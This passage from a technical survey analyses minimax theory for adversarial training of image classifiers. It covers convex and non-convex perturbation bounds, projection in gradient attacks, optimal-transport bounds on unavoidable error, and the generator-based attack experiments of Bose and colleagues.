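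The value is also a lower bound on the worst-case loss of networks of any architecture. For a finite dataset, García Trillos and García Trillos reduce its calculation to a convex problem with finitely many variables. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) studies the separate and more delicate question of whether some measurable classifier attains the value. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) cites both the two-label and the multi-label results. It studies central limit theorems for adversarial training, which describe how much the outcome of training varies from one random sample of data to another.

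### A convex distance with a gap

The distance need not be convex, but it matters whether the bound is closed. Consider the three points again, with the convex distance |x' − x| required to be strictly less than 0.5. The defender can choose any continuous function p(x) with values between 0 and 1. This class of functions is convex, and so is cross-entropy.

The attacker can now move the point 0 arbitrarily close to 0.5 but not onto it, and the same is true of 1. No two admissible sets overlap. If the attacker moves first, the defender can choose a continuous function that is close to 1 on nearly all the + data and close to 0 on nearly all the − data, with steep changes near 0.5 and 1.5. The defender can make the expected loss arbitrarily small this way, so max-min is 0.

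If the defender moves first, the function is fixed and can't change abruptly at 0.5 or 1.5. The attacker moves the points so close to these locations that the outputs are almost the same as they would be there. The loss then approaches a value of at least 0.637. Setting p = 2/3 everywhere gives a loss of exactly 0.637, so this is the min-max value, and the gap is as large as it can be. Allowing moves of exactly 0.5 closes the gap, because the attacker can then merge points with different labels.

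### The assumptions compared

Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues lists convexity of the distance among the sufficient conditions for switching min and max, but convexity is not necessary. The table compares that proposition with the theorems above.

| Theorem | Distance | Loss | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, Proposition 1 | convex | convex in the output; the proof also needs upper semicontinuity of the payoff | any measurable generator, with noise | one classifier from a convex class |
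| Meunier and colleagues, Theorem 1 | metric with compact closed balls | bounded, upper semicontinuous in the input | randomised | randomised choice from any class |
| Meunier and colleagues, Theorem 3 | metric with compact closed balls | as in Theorem 1, and convex in the classifier | randomised | one classifier from a convex class |
| Frank and Niles-Weed, two labels | norm | non-increasing function of the score, not necessarily convex | any distributions in the ∞-Wasserstein balls | any measurable score function |
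| García Trillos and colleagues, any number of labels | any closed bound, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1 | 1 minus the probability of the correct label | randomised | any measurable classifier with probabilities as output |
| García Trillos and García Trillos, any number of labels | any closed bound, if pixel values lie between 0 and 1 | convex, including cross-entropy | randomised | any measurable classifier with probabilities as output |

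## When does convexity of the distance make a difference?

Against linear classifiers, convex admissible sets let an attacker reach the equilibrium without noise. They also guarantee that when an attack program steps outside the set, there is a single nearest admissible image to return to. Switching min and max doesn't require a convex distance. A formula for the error rate that no classifier can avoid depends on the midpoint property, a different condition that is also called convexity.

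### The worst attack on a linear classifier

Bose and colleagues solve one case of their game by hand. Each label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier's prediction is the sign of the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so the attacker maximizes the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, an L∞ attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts a weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. This gives

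smallest margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, reached at x' = x − yε·sign(w).

Take w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. The original margin is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The attack lowers the first value and raises the second, so x' = (0.4, 0.3) and the margin is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The formula gives the same result, 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.47.

A defender who moves first therefore chooses the weights that minimise

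E[ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)) ].

This is the first half of Proposition 2. The proof in the appendix drops a minus sign and a factor of ε, but the formula in the main text is correct. Bose and colleagues describe the problem as L1-regularised logistic regression. Ordinary L1 regularisation adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, whereas here the term is inside the exponential, so it barely changes the loss for images with a large margin. With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3, an image with a margin of 8 has a loss of 0.0003 without the attack and 0.0005 with it.

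For any other norm, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w,

‖w‖\* = max of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

The table shows the dual norms and the attacks for w = (2, −1) and ε = 0.1.

| Bound on the change | Dual norm | Best attack | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | changes every value by ε | 0.3 |
| L2 | L2 | changes each value in proportion to its weight | 0.224 |
| L1 | L∞ | changes only the value with the largest weight | 0.2 |

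Suppose instead that the attacker may change only one value, by at most 0.1. The allowed changes form a cross, which is not convex, but the best attack again lowers the margin by 0.2, as under the L1 bound. The L1 ball also contains the points between the arms of the cross, but these don't help the attacker, because the margin at a point between a and b is a weighted average of the margins at a and b, so it can't be lower than both.

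The min-max value for linear classifiers is therefore the same for a set and for its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. Convexity matters when the attacker has to move first and can't use noise.

### An equilibrium without noise

If the best weights w\* contain no zero, the deterministic attack x − yε·sign(w\*) and the classifier w\* form an equilibrium (Proposition 2, second half).

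By construction, no attack does better against w\*. It remains to show that no classifier does better against this attack. When each weight has the same sign as in w\*, ε‖w‖₁ equals ε·w·sign(w\*), so the loss under the fixed attack equals the worst-case loss near w\*. Since the worst-case loss has its minimum at w\*, the loss under the fixed attack has zero gradient there. This loss is also convex in w, so w\* minimizes it over all weights.

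The condition on zeros is restrictive because L1 penalties tend to set weights to exactly zero. Consider one-pixel data on a scale centred at zero, with label +1 at 0.05 and label −1 at −0.05, equally likely, and let ε be 0.1. The worst-case loss is smallest at w\* = 0, where it is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Because w\* is 0, the attacker can't use its sign to choose which way to move the points. If both points stay where they are, a large positive w brings the loss close to 0, and if both move the full 0.1 towards the other class, they swap places and a large negative w does the same. The attacker should move each point by 0.05, so that both end up at 0, where every w has a loss of 0.693.

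A random attack also reaches 0.693. It leaves each point in place half the time and moves it by the full 0.1 the other half. Each label is then equally likely at −0.05 and 0.05, and the average position for each label is 0, the point the deterministic attack uses.

### Replacing a random attack with its average

Averaging works for any linear classifier if the admissible sets are convex. This argument, which Bose and colleagues do not give, extends the second half of their proposition to weights that contain zeros and to bounds other than norms.

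Suppose a randomised attack and the weights w\* form an equilibrium. For each image x with label y, let x̄ be the average of the images that the attack produces from x.

1. The attack is a best response to w\*, so all images that it produces from x have the same margin m, the smallest in the admissible set. (Exceptions can occur only with probability 0.)
2. If the admissible set is closed and convex, x̄ belongs to it.
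3. The margin is linear in the image, so x̄ also has margin m at w\*. Replacing the random images with x̄ leaves the loss at w\* unchanged.
4. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −y·x'/(1 + e^m) at each of these images. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is the same for all of them, so the average gradient is −y·x̄/(1 + e^m), which is the gradient at x̄.

The defender's best response to the random attack was w\*, so the expected gradient over the whole dataset was zero at w\*. By step 4, this gradient is still zero under the averaged attack. The loss is convex in w, so w\* remains the best response, and the averaged attack is a deterministic attack in equilibrium with w\*.

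Only step 2 uses convexity, and it concerns the admissible sets. The square-root distance passes, although it isn't convex.

When the admissible sets are not convex, an attacker that gives up noise can lose all its advantage. An example is the edge distance d(x', x) = ||x'| − |x||, where x is the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Suppose the only data point is x = 1 with label +1, the classifiers are wx, and ε = 0.1. The admissible set is then [−1.1, −0.9] ∪ [0.9, 1.1].

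- A deterministic attacker has to pick one x' from this set. If it is positive, the defender chooses a large positive w, and if it is negative, a large negative w. Either way the loss can be arbitrarily close to 0.
- A randomised attacker returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected loss is the average of ln(1 + e^(−w)) and ln(1 + e^w), which is at least ln 2 for every w.
- A defender who moves first can choose w = 0 and limit the loss to ln 2 under any attack.

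The min-max value and the max-min value with noise are both 0.693. Without noise, the max-min value is 0 because the bound excludes x' = 0, the average of 1 and −1. If the bound is |x' − x| ≤ 1.1 instead, the admissible set runs from −0.1 to 2.1. The attacker can then choose x' = 0, where every w has a loss of 0.693, and needs no noise.

An L0 bound can produce the same gap. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, the image (1, 1) has label +1, and the attacker may change one of the two values. Choosing (−1, 1) or (1, −1) with equal probability guarantees an average loss of at least 0.693. A deterministic attack achieves nothing, because any single image the attacker can choose still contains a 1, and the defender can find weights that give that image a large positive margin. An L1 bound of 2 would allow (0, 0) and close the gap.

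Like the gap in the three-point example, these gaps depend on having very few images. If half the edge data were at 0.99 and half at 1.01, a deterministic generator could send one group to −1 and the other to 1. In a large dataset with many similar images, a deterministic attacker may lose little even when the admissible sets are not convex.

Averaging also fails when the classifier is linear in fixed features of the image but not in the image itself. For example, with the features x and x², the images 0.5 and 1.5 have average features (1, 1.25), but the average image, 1, has features (1, 1). No image has the features (1, 1.25). Proposition 1 therefore still needs noise when the admissible sets are convex, because it covers fixed features and arbitrary measurable classifiers.

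### Returning to the admissible set

Most attack programs use projected gradient descent. They take a step in the direction that increases the loss, and if the result is outside the admissible set, they project it onto the set by replacing it with the nearest point inside. "Nearest" refers to straight-line distance, even when a different distance defines the set.

For the usual bounds, the projection takes a line or two of code. The table shows the projection of the change v = (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1) for each bound. The limit is 0.2, except for L0, where it is one changed value. The table does not account for the pixel range.

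| Bound | Rule | Result | Always unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | cut each change to at most ε | (0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1) | yes |
| L2 | shrink all changes by the same factor | (0.18, −0.06, 0, 0.06) | yes |
| L1 | reduce the size of every change by the same amount, stopping at 0 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | yes |
| L0 | keep the largest changes and undo the rest | (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | no |

A closed convex set always has exactly one nearest point. Suppose p and q were two different points of the set, both at the smallest possible distance r from a point z outside. Their midpoint is in the set too, and

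‖z − (p + q)/2‖² = r² − ‖p − q‖²/4,

which is less than r². The midpoint would be nearer than the nearest points, which is impossible.

Under an L0 bound, the nearest allowed change may not be unique. If an attack step produces the change (0.3, 0.3) and only one value may differ from the original, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) are equally near. Near such a tie, a tiny difference in the step can change the projection a lot. The changes (0.31, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.31) are 0.014 apart, but their projections, (0.31, 0) and (0, 0.31), are 0.44 apart. Projection onto a convex set can't cause such jumps, because it never increases the distance between two points.

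The pixel range complicates the L2 rule. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, note that projecting first onto the pixel range and then onto the L2 ball at least gives an admissible image. The second projection moves the image straight towards the original, and because both lie within the pixel range, which is convex, the result does too, though it isn't always the nearest admissible image.

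A unique nearest point can still be hard to find, and projection onto a non-convex set can be easy. Projection onto the non-convex L0 bound needs only a sort, while the convex Wasserstein bound requires a specialised algorithm. Norms such as L1.5 and L8 are also convex, but Liang and colleagues count them among the distances that existing projection attacks can't handle, because they have no simple projection formula.

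The attack problem can still be hard when the set is convex, because a deep network's loss can have many local maxima inside the set, and an attack program can stop at any of them.

### Solvers that do not project

Liang and colleagues avoid projection by using a solver for general constrained problems, which they call PWCF. It needs only the values and gradients of the loss and the distance, and both functions may have kinks. At each step, it uses past gradients to estimate the curvature and picks a direction that balances a higher loss against a smaller violation of the bound. Intermediate points may lie outside the admissible set. The solver stops when the violation is negligible and no direction is expected to bring a real improvement.

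Liang and colleagues had to adapt the method even for L∞. The gradient of the largest change involves only the values that changed the most, often just one, so a correction would fix the image one value at a time. They therefore give each value its own upper and lower limit, which makes 6,144 inequalities for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. They then combine all the violations into a single number, their L2 length, and require it to be zero. If one value is 0.03 over its limit and another 0.04, the combined violation is 0.05. In the case they plot, only the version with both changes finished within the 600-second limit.

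They also cap the loss at 0.01. The loss is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so it is at least zero once the attack succeeds. Without the cap, the solver would keep raising the loss of an image that already fools the network instead of meeting the distance bound.

Their main test of a non-convex bound uses LPIPS, the distance between network features, with a limit of 0.5. The target is an ImageNet network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against LPIPS attacks. The other three attacks in the table also come from Laidlaw and colleagues. An attack counts as a success only if the final image is within the bound.

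| Attack | How it handles the bound | Final images outside the bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | replaces the features with a linear approximation, then projects | 0% | 38.5% |
| Fast-LPA | adds a penalty for exceeding the bound; faster version | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | adds a penalty for exceeding the bound | 0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | general constrained solver | 0% | 100% |

This network withstood the projection attack on 61.5% of the images, but PWCF fooled it on every one, so a test with the projection attack alone would have overstated its robustness. All four attacks did worse with cross-entropy as the loss, but their order was similar. PWCF succeeded on 93.6% of images and LPA on 80.5%.

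LPIPS is non-convex and also lacks a projection formula, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that approximate projection can seriously overstate robustness.

PWCF is less useful under norms with a projection formula. Against a CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, it reduced accuracy to 81.0%, compared with 81.1% for the projection attack in AutoAttack. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, it reduced accuracy to 72.8%, compared with 68.0%, so it missed adversarial examples that the projection attack found. The two attacks together reduced accuracy to 67.1%, because each found some examples that the other missed.

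Liang and colleagues also report 100% success under L1.5 and L8. These results show only that the solver runs, because the budgets for the robust network allow every value of a 224 × 224 image to change by about 40/255, ten times the usual ImageNet limit. Liang and colleagues say they did not try to choose reasonable budgets.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also uses PWCF to search for the smallest successful perturbation. It finds that the combination of distance, loss and solver affects how many values an attack changes.

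### When a penalty replaces the bound

So far, only the shape of the admissible sets has mattered, but an attack that replaces the bound with a penalty depends on the distance function itself. It minimises λ·d(x', x) minus the loss, and λ determines how far the image moves.

Suppose one pixel can rise by v, from 0 to 1, and the loss rises by the same amount v. The bounds √v ≤ 0.3, v ≤ 0.09 and v² ≤ 0.0081 are equivalent, and under each of them the best attack is v = 0.09. As penalties they behave differently:

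- With v², the attack minimises λv² − v and chooses v = 1/(2λ) if λ is at least 0.5. Setting λ to 5.56 gives 0.09.
- With v, the attack minimises λv − v. At λ = 1, every v is equally good, including 0.09, while any other λ leads to 0 or 1.
- With √v, the attack minimises λ√v − v. This function is strictly concave, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. No λ gives 0.09.

In general, if the distance is convex and the loss is concave in the image, every solution of the bounded problem also solves the penalised problem for some λ. This can fail for a non-convex distance, even when all its admissible sets are convex. Deep networks lack this guarantee under any distance, because their loss isn't concave. LPA nevertheless did well with a non-convex distance and a penalty.

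### The midpoint property

A metric space has the midpoint property if any two points a and b have a third point m with

d(a, m) = d(m, b) = d(a, b)/2.

Metric geometers call spaces with such in-between points convex, but this is a different condition from convexity of x' ↦ d(x', x). Every norm satisfies both conditions. The metric |x'³ − x³| on single pixel values has midpoints but isn't convex in x'. Under this metric, the midpoint of 0 and 1 is the cube root of 0.5, about 0.79.

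The property matters for a formula from Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. They consider two equally likely labels and ask for the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach under attack. Their answer is

R\* = ½·[1 − D],

where D comes from pairing the data of one label with the data of the other. It is the smallest possible share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. The attacker can bring the two points of any closer pair together at their midpoint, where the classifier has to get one of them wrong.

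For example, suppose one label has points at 0 and 1, the other has points at 0.1 and 5, and ε is 0.1. The best pairing matches 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 5. One of the two pairs is more than 2ε = 0.2 apart, so D = 1/2 and R\* = 1/4. This value of R\* is correct because the attacker can move 0 and 0.1 to the same point, and the classifier then gets one of the four points wrong.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, use the midpoint property to prove that min-max equals max-min for the error rate when the defender may choose any measurable decision region. Fan's theorem doesn't apply here, because the average of two regions isn't a region. Their proof compares D with the total variation distance between the two altered distributions, the share of probability that the attacker fails to bring together. It has two steps:

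1. If the attacker brings two points together, each has moved at most ε, so they were at most 2ε apart. The attacker therefore can't merge more than a share 1 − D of the data. This step uses only the triangle inequality.
2. If two paired points are at most 2ε apart, the attacker moves both to their midpoint, at most ε from each. This merges a share 1 − D. Here the midpoint property is essential.

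The result also covers labels that are not equally common. For norms, Pydi and Jog also prove that a best classifier exists. For other spaces with midpoints, they prove only that each side can get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium.

Without midpoints, the second step can fail. Suppose a space has only two points, one for each label, at distance 1, and ε = 0.5. An adversary can't move either point, because the other is more than ε away. A classifier can label both correctly, so the true error rate under attack is 0. But the points are not more than 2ε = 1 apart, so D = 0 and the formula wrongly gives 1/2. The switching result still holds, since min-max and max-min are both 0.

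This example contradicts Theorem 7 in the January 2022 version of the later paper, which states the formula without requiring the midpoint property. The proof treats expanding a set by ε twice as the same as expanding it once by 2ε. In the two-point space, expanding either point by 0.5 adds nothing, even when repeated, while expanding it by 1 adds the other point. The 2019 paper's setting was Hilbert spaces, such as images under L2, where the two expansions agree. The switching theorems for general spaces in the 2022 paper assume midpoints, so the example doesn't affect them.

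The formula can overstate the unavoidable error but never understate it, because points that the attacker can merge are never more than 2ε apart. This matters because Pydi and Jog use the formula to calculate limits for real image collections that should hold for every classifier.

The square-root distance shows that convex admissible sets are not enough to make the formula correct. With √|x' − x| ≤ 0.3, a pixel can move by at most 0.09, so the attacker can merge two values only if they are at most 0.18 apart. The formula counts all pairs with √|a − b| ≤ 0.6 as mergeable, including values up to 0.36 apart. Writing the bound as |x' − x| ≤ 0.09 leaves the game unchanged and makes the formula correct.

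Stored images can cause a similar error. Bose and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.03125, which is just under eight levels, so each image can move by only seven whole levels. The attacker can therefore merge images up to 14 levels apart, but the formula also counts images 15 levels apart as mergeable. The formula is correct when the limit is exactly eight levels.

The formula still holds for L0, even though L0 isn't convex and lacks exact midpoints when two images differ in an odd number of values. If two images differ in at most 2k values and the attacker may change k in each, the differing values can be split into two groups of at most k. The first image can copy one group from the second, and the second can copy the other group from the first, which makes the images identical. With k = 1, for example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) can both become (1, 0).

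The formula requires that any two points at most 2ε apart have overlapping admissible sets. For a finite dataset, one can drop the distance from the formula and let D be the smallest possible share of pairs whose admissible sets don't overlap. This version is correct for any bound, convex or not. In the two-point example, the sets don't overlap, so D is 1 and the unavoidable error is 0.

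## Does the result cover the generators and networks that are trained in practice?

The result does not directly cover the generators and networks that are trained in practice. In Proposition 1 of Bose and colleagues, the attacker can use any measurable generator within the bound, and the classifiers must form a convex class. In their experiments, the generator is a network whose output layer, by their description, reaches only part of the admissible set. The classifiers are networks with fixed architectures, which don't form a convex class.

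### Keeping a generator within the bound

A network's raw outputs can be any numbers, so the attacker needs a way to keep the altered image within ε of the original. For L∞, the simplest is an output layer that cannot exceed the bound. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) computes the change to each value as

δ = ε·tanh(u),

where u is the raw output and tanh maps every number to one between −1 and 1. For example, u = 0.5 gives a change of 0.46ε and u = 3 gives 0.995ε. The bound holds for every input, but the pixel range may not, because a white pixel can rise to 1 + ε. Clipping the result to between 0 and 1 fixes this. It can't break the bound, because it only moves a value back towards the original.

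The attacker can also let the generator output any change and project the result onto the admissible set. An exact projection guarantees the bound for every input, but it can hinder training. With ε = 0.03, changes of 0.05 and 0.06 are both cut to 0.03, so the loss is the same for both. Its gradient with respect to the generator's output is therefore zero, and training can't correct that output. By contrast, the gradient of tanh becomes small for large inputs but never quite reaches zero.

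Penalizing distance during training does not guarantee that perturbations stay within a bound. *AdvGAN++* (2019) states a norm bound but limits the change by adding the L2 distance to the training loss. Suppose the bound is 0.5 and each unit of distance adds 1 to the loss. Moving an image by 1.2 instead of 0.5 then adds 0.7 to the distance term, so breaking the bound lowers the total loss whenever the longer move reduces the attack term by more than 0.7. In the LPIPS tests by Liang and colleagues, one penalty attack left 41.6% of its final images outside the bound.

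Some generators limit something other than pixel changes. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generator on examples of ordinary changes and limits the size of its input code z, so the permitted images are all g(z, x) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. A small code can still produce a large pixel change. The permitted codes form a convex set, but the images may not, as with rotations and shifts. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) uses no pixel limit and reports success rates of up to 91% for any wrong label and 93% for a chosen one, so these figures are not comparable with success rates at a fixed ε.

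### The output layer that Bose and colleagues describe

Bose and colleagues write that they scale the generator's output to between 0 and 1, subtract the clean image and multiply by ε. If o is the scaled output, the altered image is

x' = x + ε(o − x) = (1 − ε)x + εo.

This blends the original with another image, o, at an opacity of ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no value moves by more than ε and none leaves the pixel range, so the result needs no clipping. (If the program standardises pixel values first, the guarantee fails. A value of 2 would then move by up to 2ε.)

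The blend can't reach the whole admissible set. It can lower a pixel value x by at most εx and raise it by at most ε(1 − x), so the values it can reach form an interval of width ε. The L∞ bound allows an interval of width 2ε, except near black and white. The table shows the difference for ε = 0.1.

| Original value | Changes allowed by the bound and pixel range | Changes the blend can approach |
|---|---|---|
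| 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

The restriction hardly matters on MNIST, where most pixels are black or white. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 0.03125, a mid-grey value can move by about four levels instead of eight.

The program may not work this way. The architecture tables in the appendix to Bose and colleagues' paper end with tanh and list no subtraction, and tanh multiplied by ε would reach the full range. Bose and colleagues also remark that their CIFAR-10 generator does not change white backgrounds. This is consistent with the blend, which leaves a white pixel unchanged when o is close to 1, but clipping could have the same effect.

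If the program does follow the description, the attacker can't use every measurable generator within the bound, and the value of the game can be lower. Let ε be 0.1, and let the data be two equally likely one-pixel images, 0.42 with label + and 0.58 with label −. Under the full bound, the attacker can move both to 0.5, where every classifier has an expected loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693. The blend can move the first image only to values between 0.378 and 0.478, and the second only to values between 0.522 and 0.622. A classifier can tell these ranges apart, so the value is 0. In general, the blend can merge two values only if they are less than ε/(1 − ε) apart, which for small ε is about half the 2ε allowed under the full bound.

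The order of min and max can still be irrelevant in this smaller game. With their endpoints included, the sets that the blend can reach are closed boxes, and the theorems for closed bounds apply to them. To reach the full range, the layer could use

x' = l + (u − l)·o, with l = max(0, x − ε) and u = min(1, x + ε).

The generator's noise is also limited to a random choice among as many categories as there are labels, with probabilities that the network computes from the image. With ten labels, the generator can return at most ten altered versions of an image. An equal mixture of two such generators may return 20, so the set of adversarial distributions isn't convex. Ten versions may be enough in practice, since the best attack on the three points needed only two versions of the middle point, but Proposition 1 doesn't establish this.

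| Method | Pixel bound guaranteed for every input? | Range for a value of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ε·tanh(u) | yes | −ε to ε |
| Blend described by Bose and colleagues | yes, for pixel values from 0 to 1 | −ε/2 to ε/2 |
| Projection afterwards | yes, if exact | −ε to ε |
| Penalty in the training loss | no | no fixed limit |
| Limit on the code z | no | depends on the generator |

### Why networks are only "almost convex"

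The class of networks with one input x and a single hidden ReLU neuron isn't convex. One such network computes max(x, 0) and another computes max(−x, 0). Their average is |x|/2, which falls and then rises as x grows. No network in the class can compute this average, because the output of a network with one hidden neuron either never falls or never rises. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it.

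Bose and colleagues say that they do not prove Proposition 1 for neural networks. They expect networks to approximate the equilibrium because large networks can approximate almost any function and because networks form an "almost convex" set. The second reason comes from *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020). Gidel also worked on the attack paper.

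Gidel and colleagues study games in which the payoff is not convex in the networks' weights but is well behaved in what the networks compute. Their proof has three steps:

1. Let each player use averages of networks as well as single networks. These averages form a convex set, and the enlarged game has an equilibrium.
2. Replace each player's average with an average of relatively few networks, at a small cost in payoff.
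3. Build one larger network that computes this smaller average, with the original networks side by side inside it.

Random sampling shows why a few networks can be enough to approximate an equilibrium strategy. Suppose the strategy averages a million networks, and the payoff is linear and lies between 0 and 1. If we draw 100 of the networks at random, their average payoff against a fixed opponent has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. A full proof has to cover all opponents at once. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) likewise uses finite averages to approximate equilibria between randomising players.

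"Almost convex" therefore means that an average of small networks belongs to a class of larger networks. Averaging a hundred networks with a million weights each gives one network with about a hundred million weights. An attacker who knows only that the target is a ResNet-18, a common image network, can safely prepare for this larger class, but doing so is pessimistic because the class contains better defences than any single ResNet-18.

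The theorem doesn't directly apply to the attack game. Gidel and colleagues assume that the payoff is linear for both players, whereas cross-entropy is convex but not linear in the classifier's output. Bose and colleagues describe the theorem as a result for a related setting and leave an extension to future work.

An attacker doesn't need such a theorem to guarantee the max-min value, because a generator that achieves this value guarantees it even when the min-max value is higher. But an equilibrium gives training a target, and without one, the generator and classifier may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely.

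If the defender may choose a network at random, the class of networks doesn't have to be convex. The main theorem of Meunier and colleagues then applies if the loss meets its conditions, and they note that the error count for two labels meets them for networks with continuous activation functions. They also show that randomising doesn't help a defender who moves second, so the max-min value for single networks equals the min-max value for randomly chosen ones. Any gap between the min-max and max-min values for single networks is therefore what the defender loses by committing to one network.

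### When the unrestricted game has value zero

Bose and colleagues name two main cases for Proposition 1. An attacker learns little about the usual image datasets from one of them, the class of all measurable classifiers.

If images with different labels in a finite dataset are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier withstands every attack on that dataset. This classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct label throughout each admissible set, so the min-max and max-min values are both 0. Every generator is then optimal, including one that returns its input unchanged.

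The measured separations between classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are three to seven times the usual ε, which suggests that this is the relevant case for both datasets. Attacks on them must therefore succeed because of the limits of trained networks rather than because the classes overlap. A useful hypothesis class has to reflect those limits, for example by containing only the functions a given architecture learns from a given amount of data. Such a class is not convex, and no simple formula describes it.

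The other main case is linear classifiers with fixed features. The game can have a positive value with these classifiers, as it does for the three points on a line. But this case doesn't cover deep networks, because they learn their features during training.

### The experiments of Bose and colleagues

The 2020 experiments test whether an attack prepared on one network also fools others. All attacks used the same L∞ budgets, 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03125 on CIFAR-10. If the generator used the blend, it could perturb images less than the other attacks could, so larger perturbations can't explain why it did better.

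In the first test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training images. Bose and colleagues trained classifiers on separate random parts of each dataset, prepared the attack on one classifier and applied it to the rest. They compared the generator with four gradient attacks. The momentum attack carries part of each step into the next, and the input-diversity attack also transforms the image at random during the attack. The translation-invariant attack adds smoothing. The skip-gradient attack uses connections that bypass layers, but LeNet, the MNIST network, has no such connections.

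| Attack | Success on MNIST (LeNet) | Success on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.5% | 56.8% |
| Input diversity | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Translation-invariant | 85.4% | 9.1% |
| Skip gradient | not applicable | 60.5% |
| Generator of Bose and colleagues | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The generator tied with the input-diversity attack on MNIST and beat it by three points on CIFAR-10, a statistically significant difference. When the attacker had the target's full training data, the generator did better on MNIST (98.9% against 95.9%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (98.5% against 99.9%).

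The largest gains came when the attacker did not know the architecture. The next table shows error rates averaged over five CIFAR-10 architectures, including the one used to prepare the attack.

| Network used to prepare the attack | Generator | Input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.4% | 68.2% |
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 62.7% |
| Wide ResNet, first version | 77.5% | 87.9% |
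| Wide ResNet, new version | 88.7% | 87.9% |

The Wide ResNet results, which appear only in the appendix, show that the generator's performance depends on how it is trained. Its error rate against VGG-16 rose from 40.8% in the first version to 86.2% in the new one.

Robust targets were much harder to fool. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the generator raised the error rate from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the best of the other attacks reached 17.2%. With full access to the same network, AutoAttack causes an error rate of about 56% at 8/255. Against four CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples from several other networks, the generator caused error rates of 41.4% to 52.2%. Bose and colleagues were able to train only one such target per architecture, so these results don't show how much the error rate varies between targets.

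The training also differs from the game in Proposition 1. The program updates the generator up to 20 times on each batch, stopping early if the generator fools the classifier, and then updates the classifier. Bose and colleagues found that the most effective attacks came from also giving the classifier some form of adversarial training. It makes sense to train the generator against a more robust classifier, but it means that the experiments don't isolate the effect of the game. One reviewer of the paper made a related objection, that there was no evidence the method was better than simply training several networks and attacking them all, and also criticised the resources the method requires.

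### Testing whether min-max equals max-min

These success rates don't test the switching result, because a generator can transfer well when the two values differ and badly when they are equal. A direct test would fix the trained generator and look for the best classifier against it, then fix the trained classifier and look for the best attack. If the two resulting losses are equal, the generator and classifier form an equilibrium.

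With deep networks, the searches for the best classifier and the strongest attack are both imperfect, which makes the gap look too small. Suppose the best possible classifier has a loss of 0.5 against the generator, but training finds one with a loss of 0.6. The strongest attack on the trained classifier causes a loss of 0.9, but the attack program finds one that causes only 0.75. The measured gap is then 0.15, while the true gap is 0.4.

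A small game avoids most of this difficulty. Mofakhami (2022), in *Hacker Report on the Adversarial Example Games paper*, reproduced the game on two crescents of points for a university course. The attacker tried 500 random positions within ε = 0.2 of each point and chose the one with the highest loss. Mofakhami then retrained the classifier until its loss almost stopped changing. The loss settled for linear classifiers and for polynomials of degree 3 and 5, with lower values for higher degrees.

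A loss that has stopped changing is not enough to establish an equilibrium. In the MNIST experiment by Hamm and Mehra, the error after retraining barely changed between rounds, although each side could still beat the other's last move. Mofakhami has better evidence for the linear case. When the attacker used the formula from Proposition 2, the classifier's weights kept moving closer to the optimal weights that Bose and colleagues had derived.

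The image experiments were harder to repeat. Mofakhami found that the public code lacked the trained classifiers it needed, and still got errors after the authors supplied them.

### Algorithms that look for an equilibrium

Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee for a defender who chooses at random among L fixed classifiers. Each round computes the strongest attack on the current mixture, measures every classifier's loss under that attack and shifts probability towards the classifiers with lower losses. If the loss never exceeds M and each attack is accurate to within δ, then after T rounds the best mixture so far is within

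2δ + 2M·√(L/T)

of the optimum. With four classifiers, M = 1 and perfect attacks, 6,400 rounds guarantee a difference of at most 0.05. The hard part is finding the strongest attack, which is NP-hard in general.

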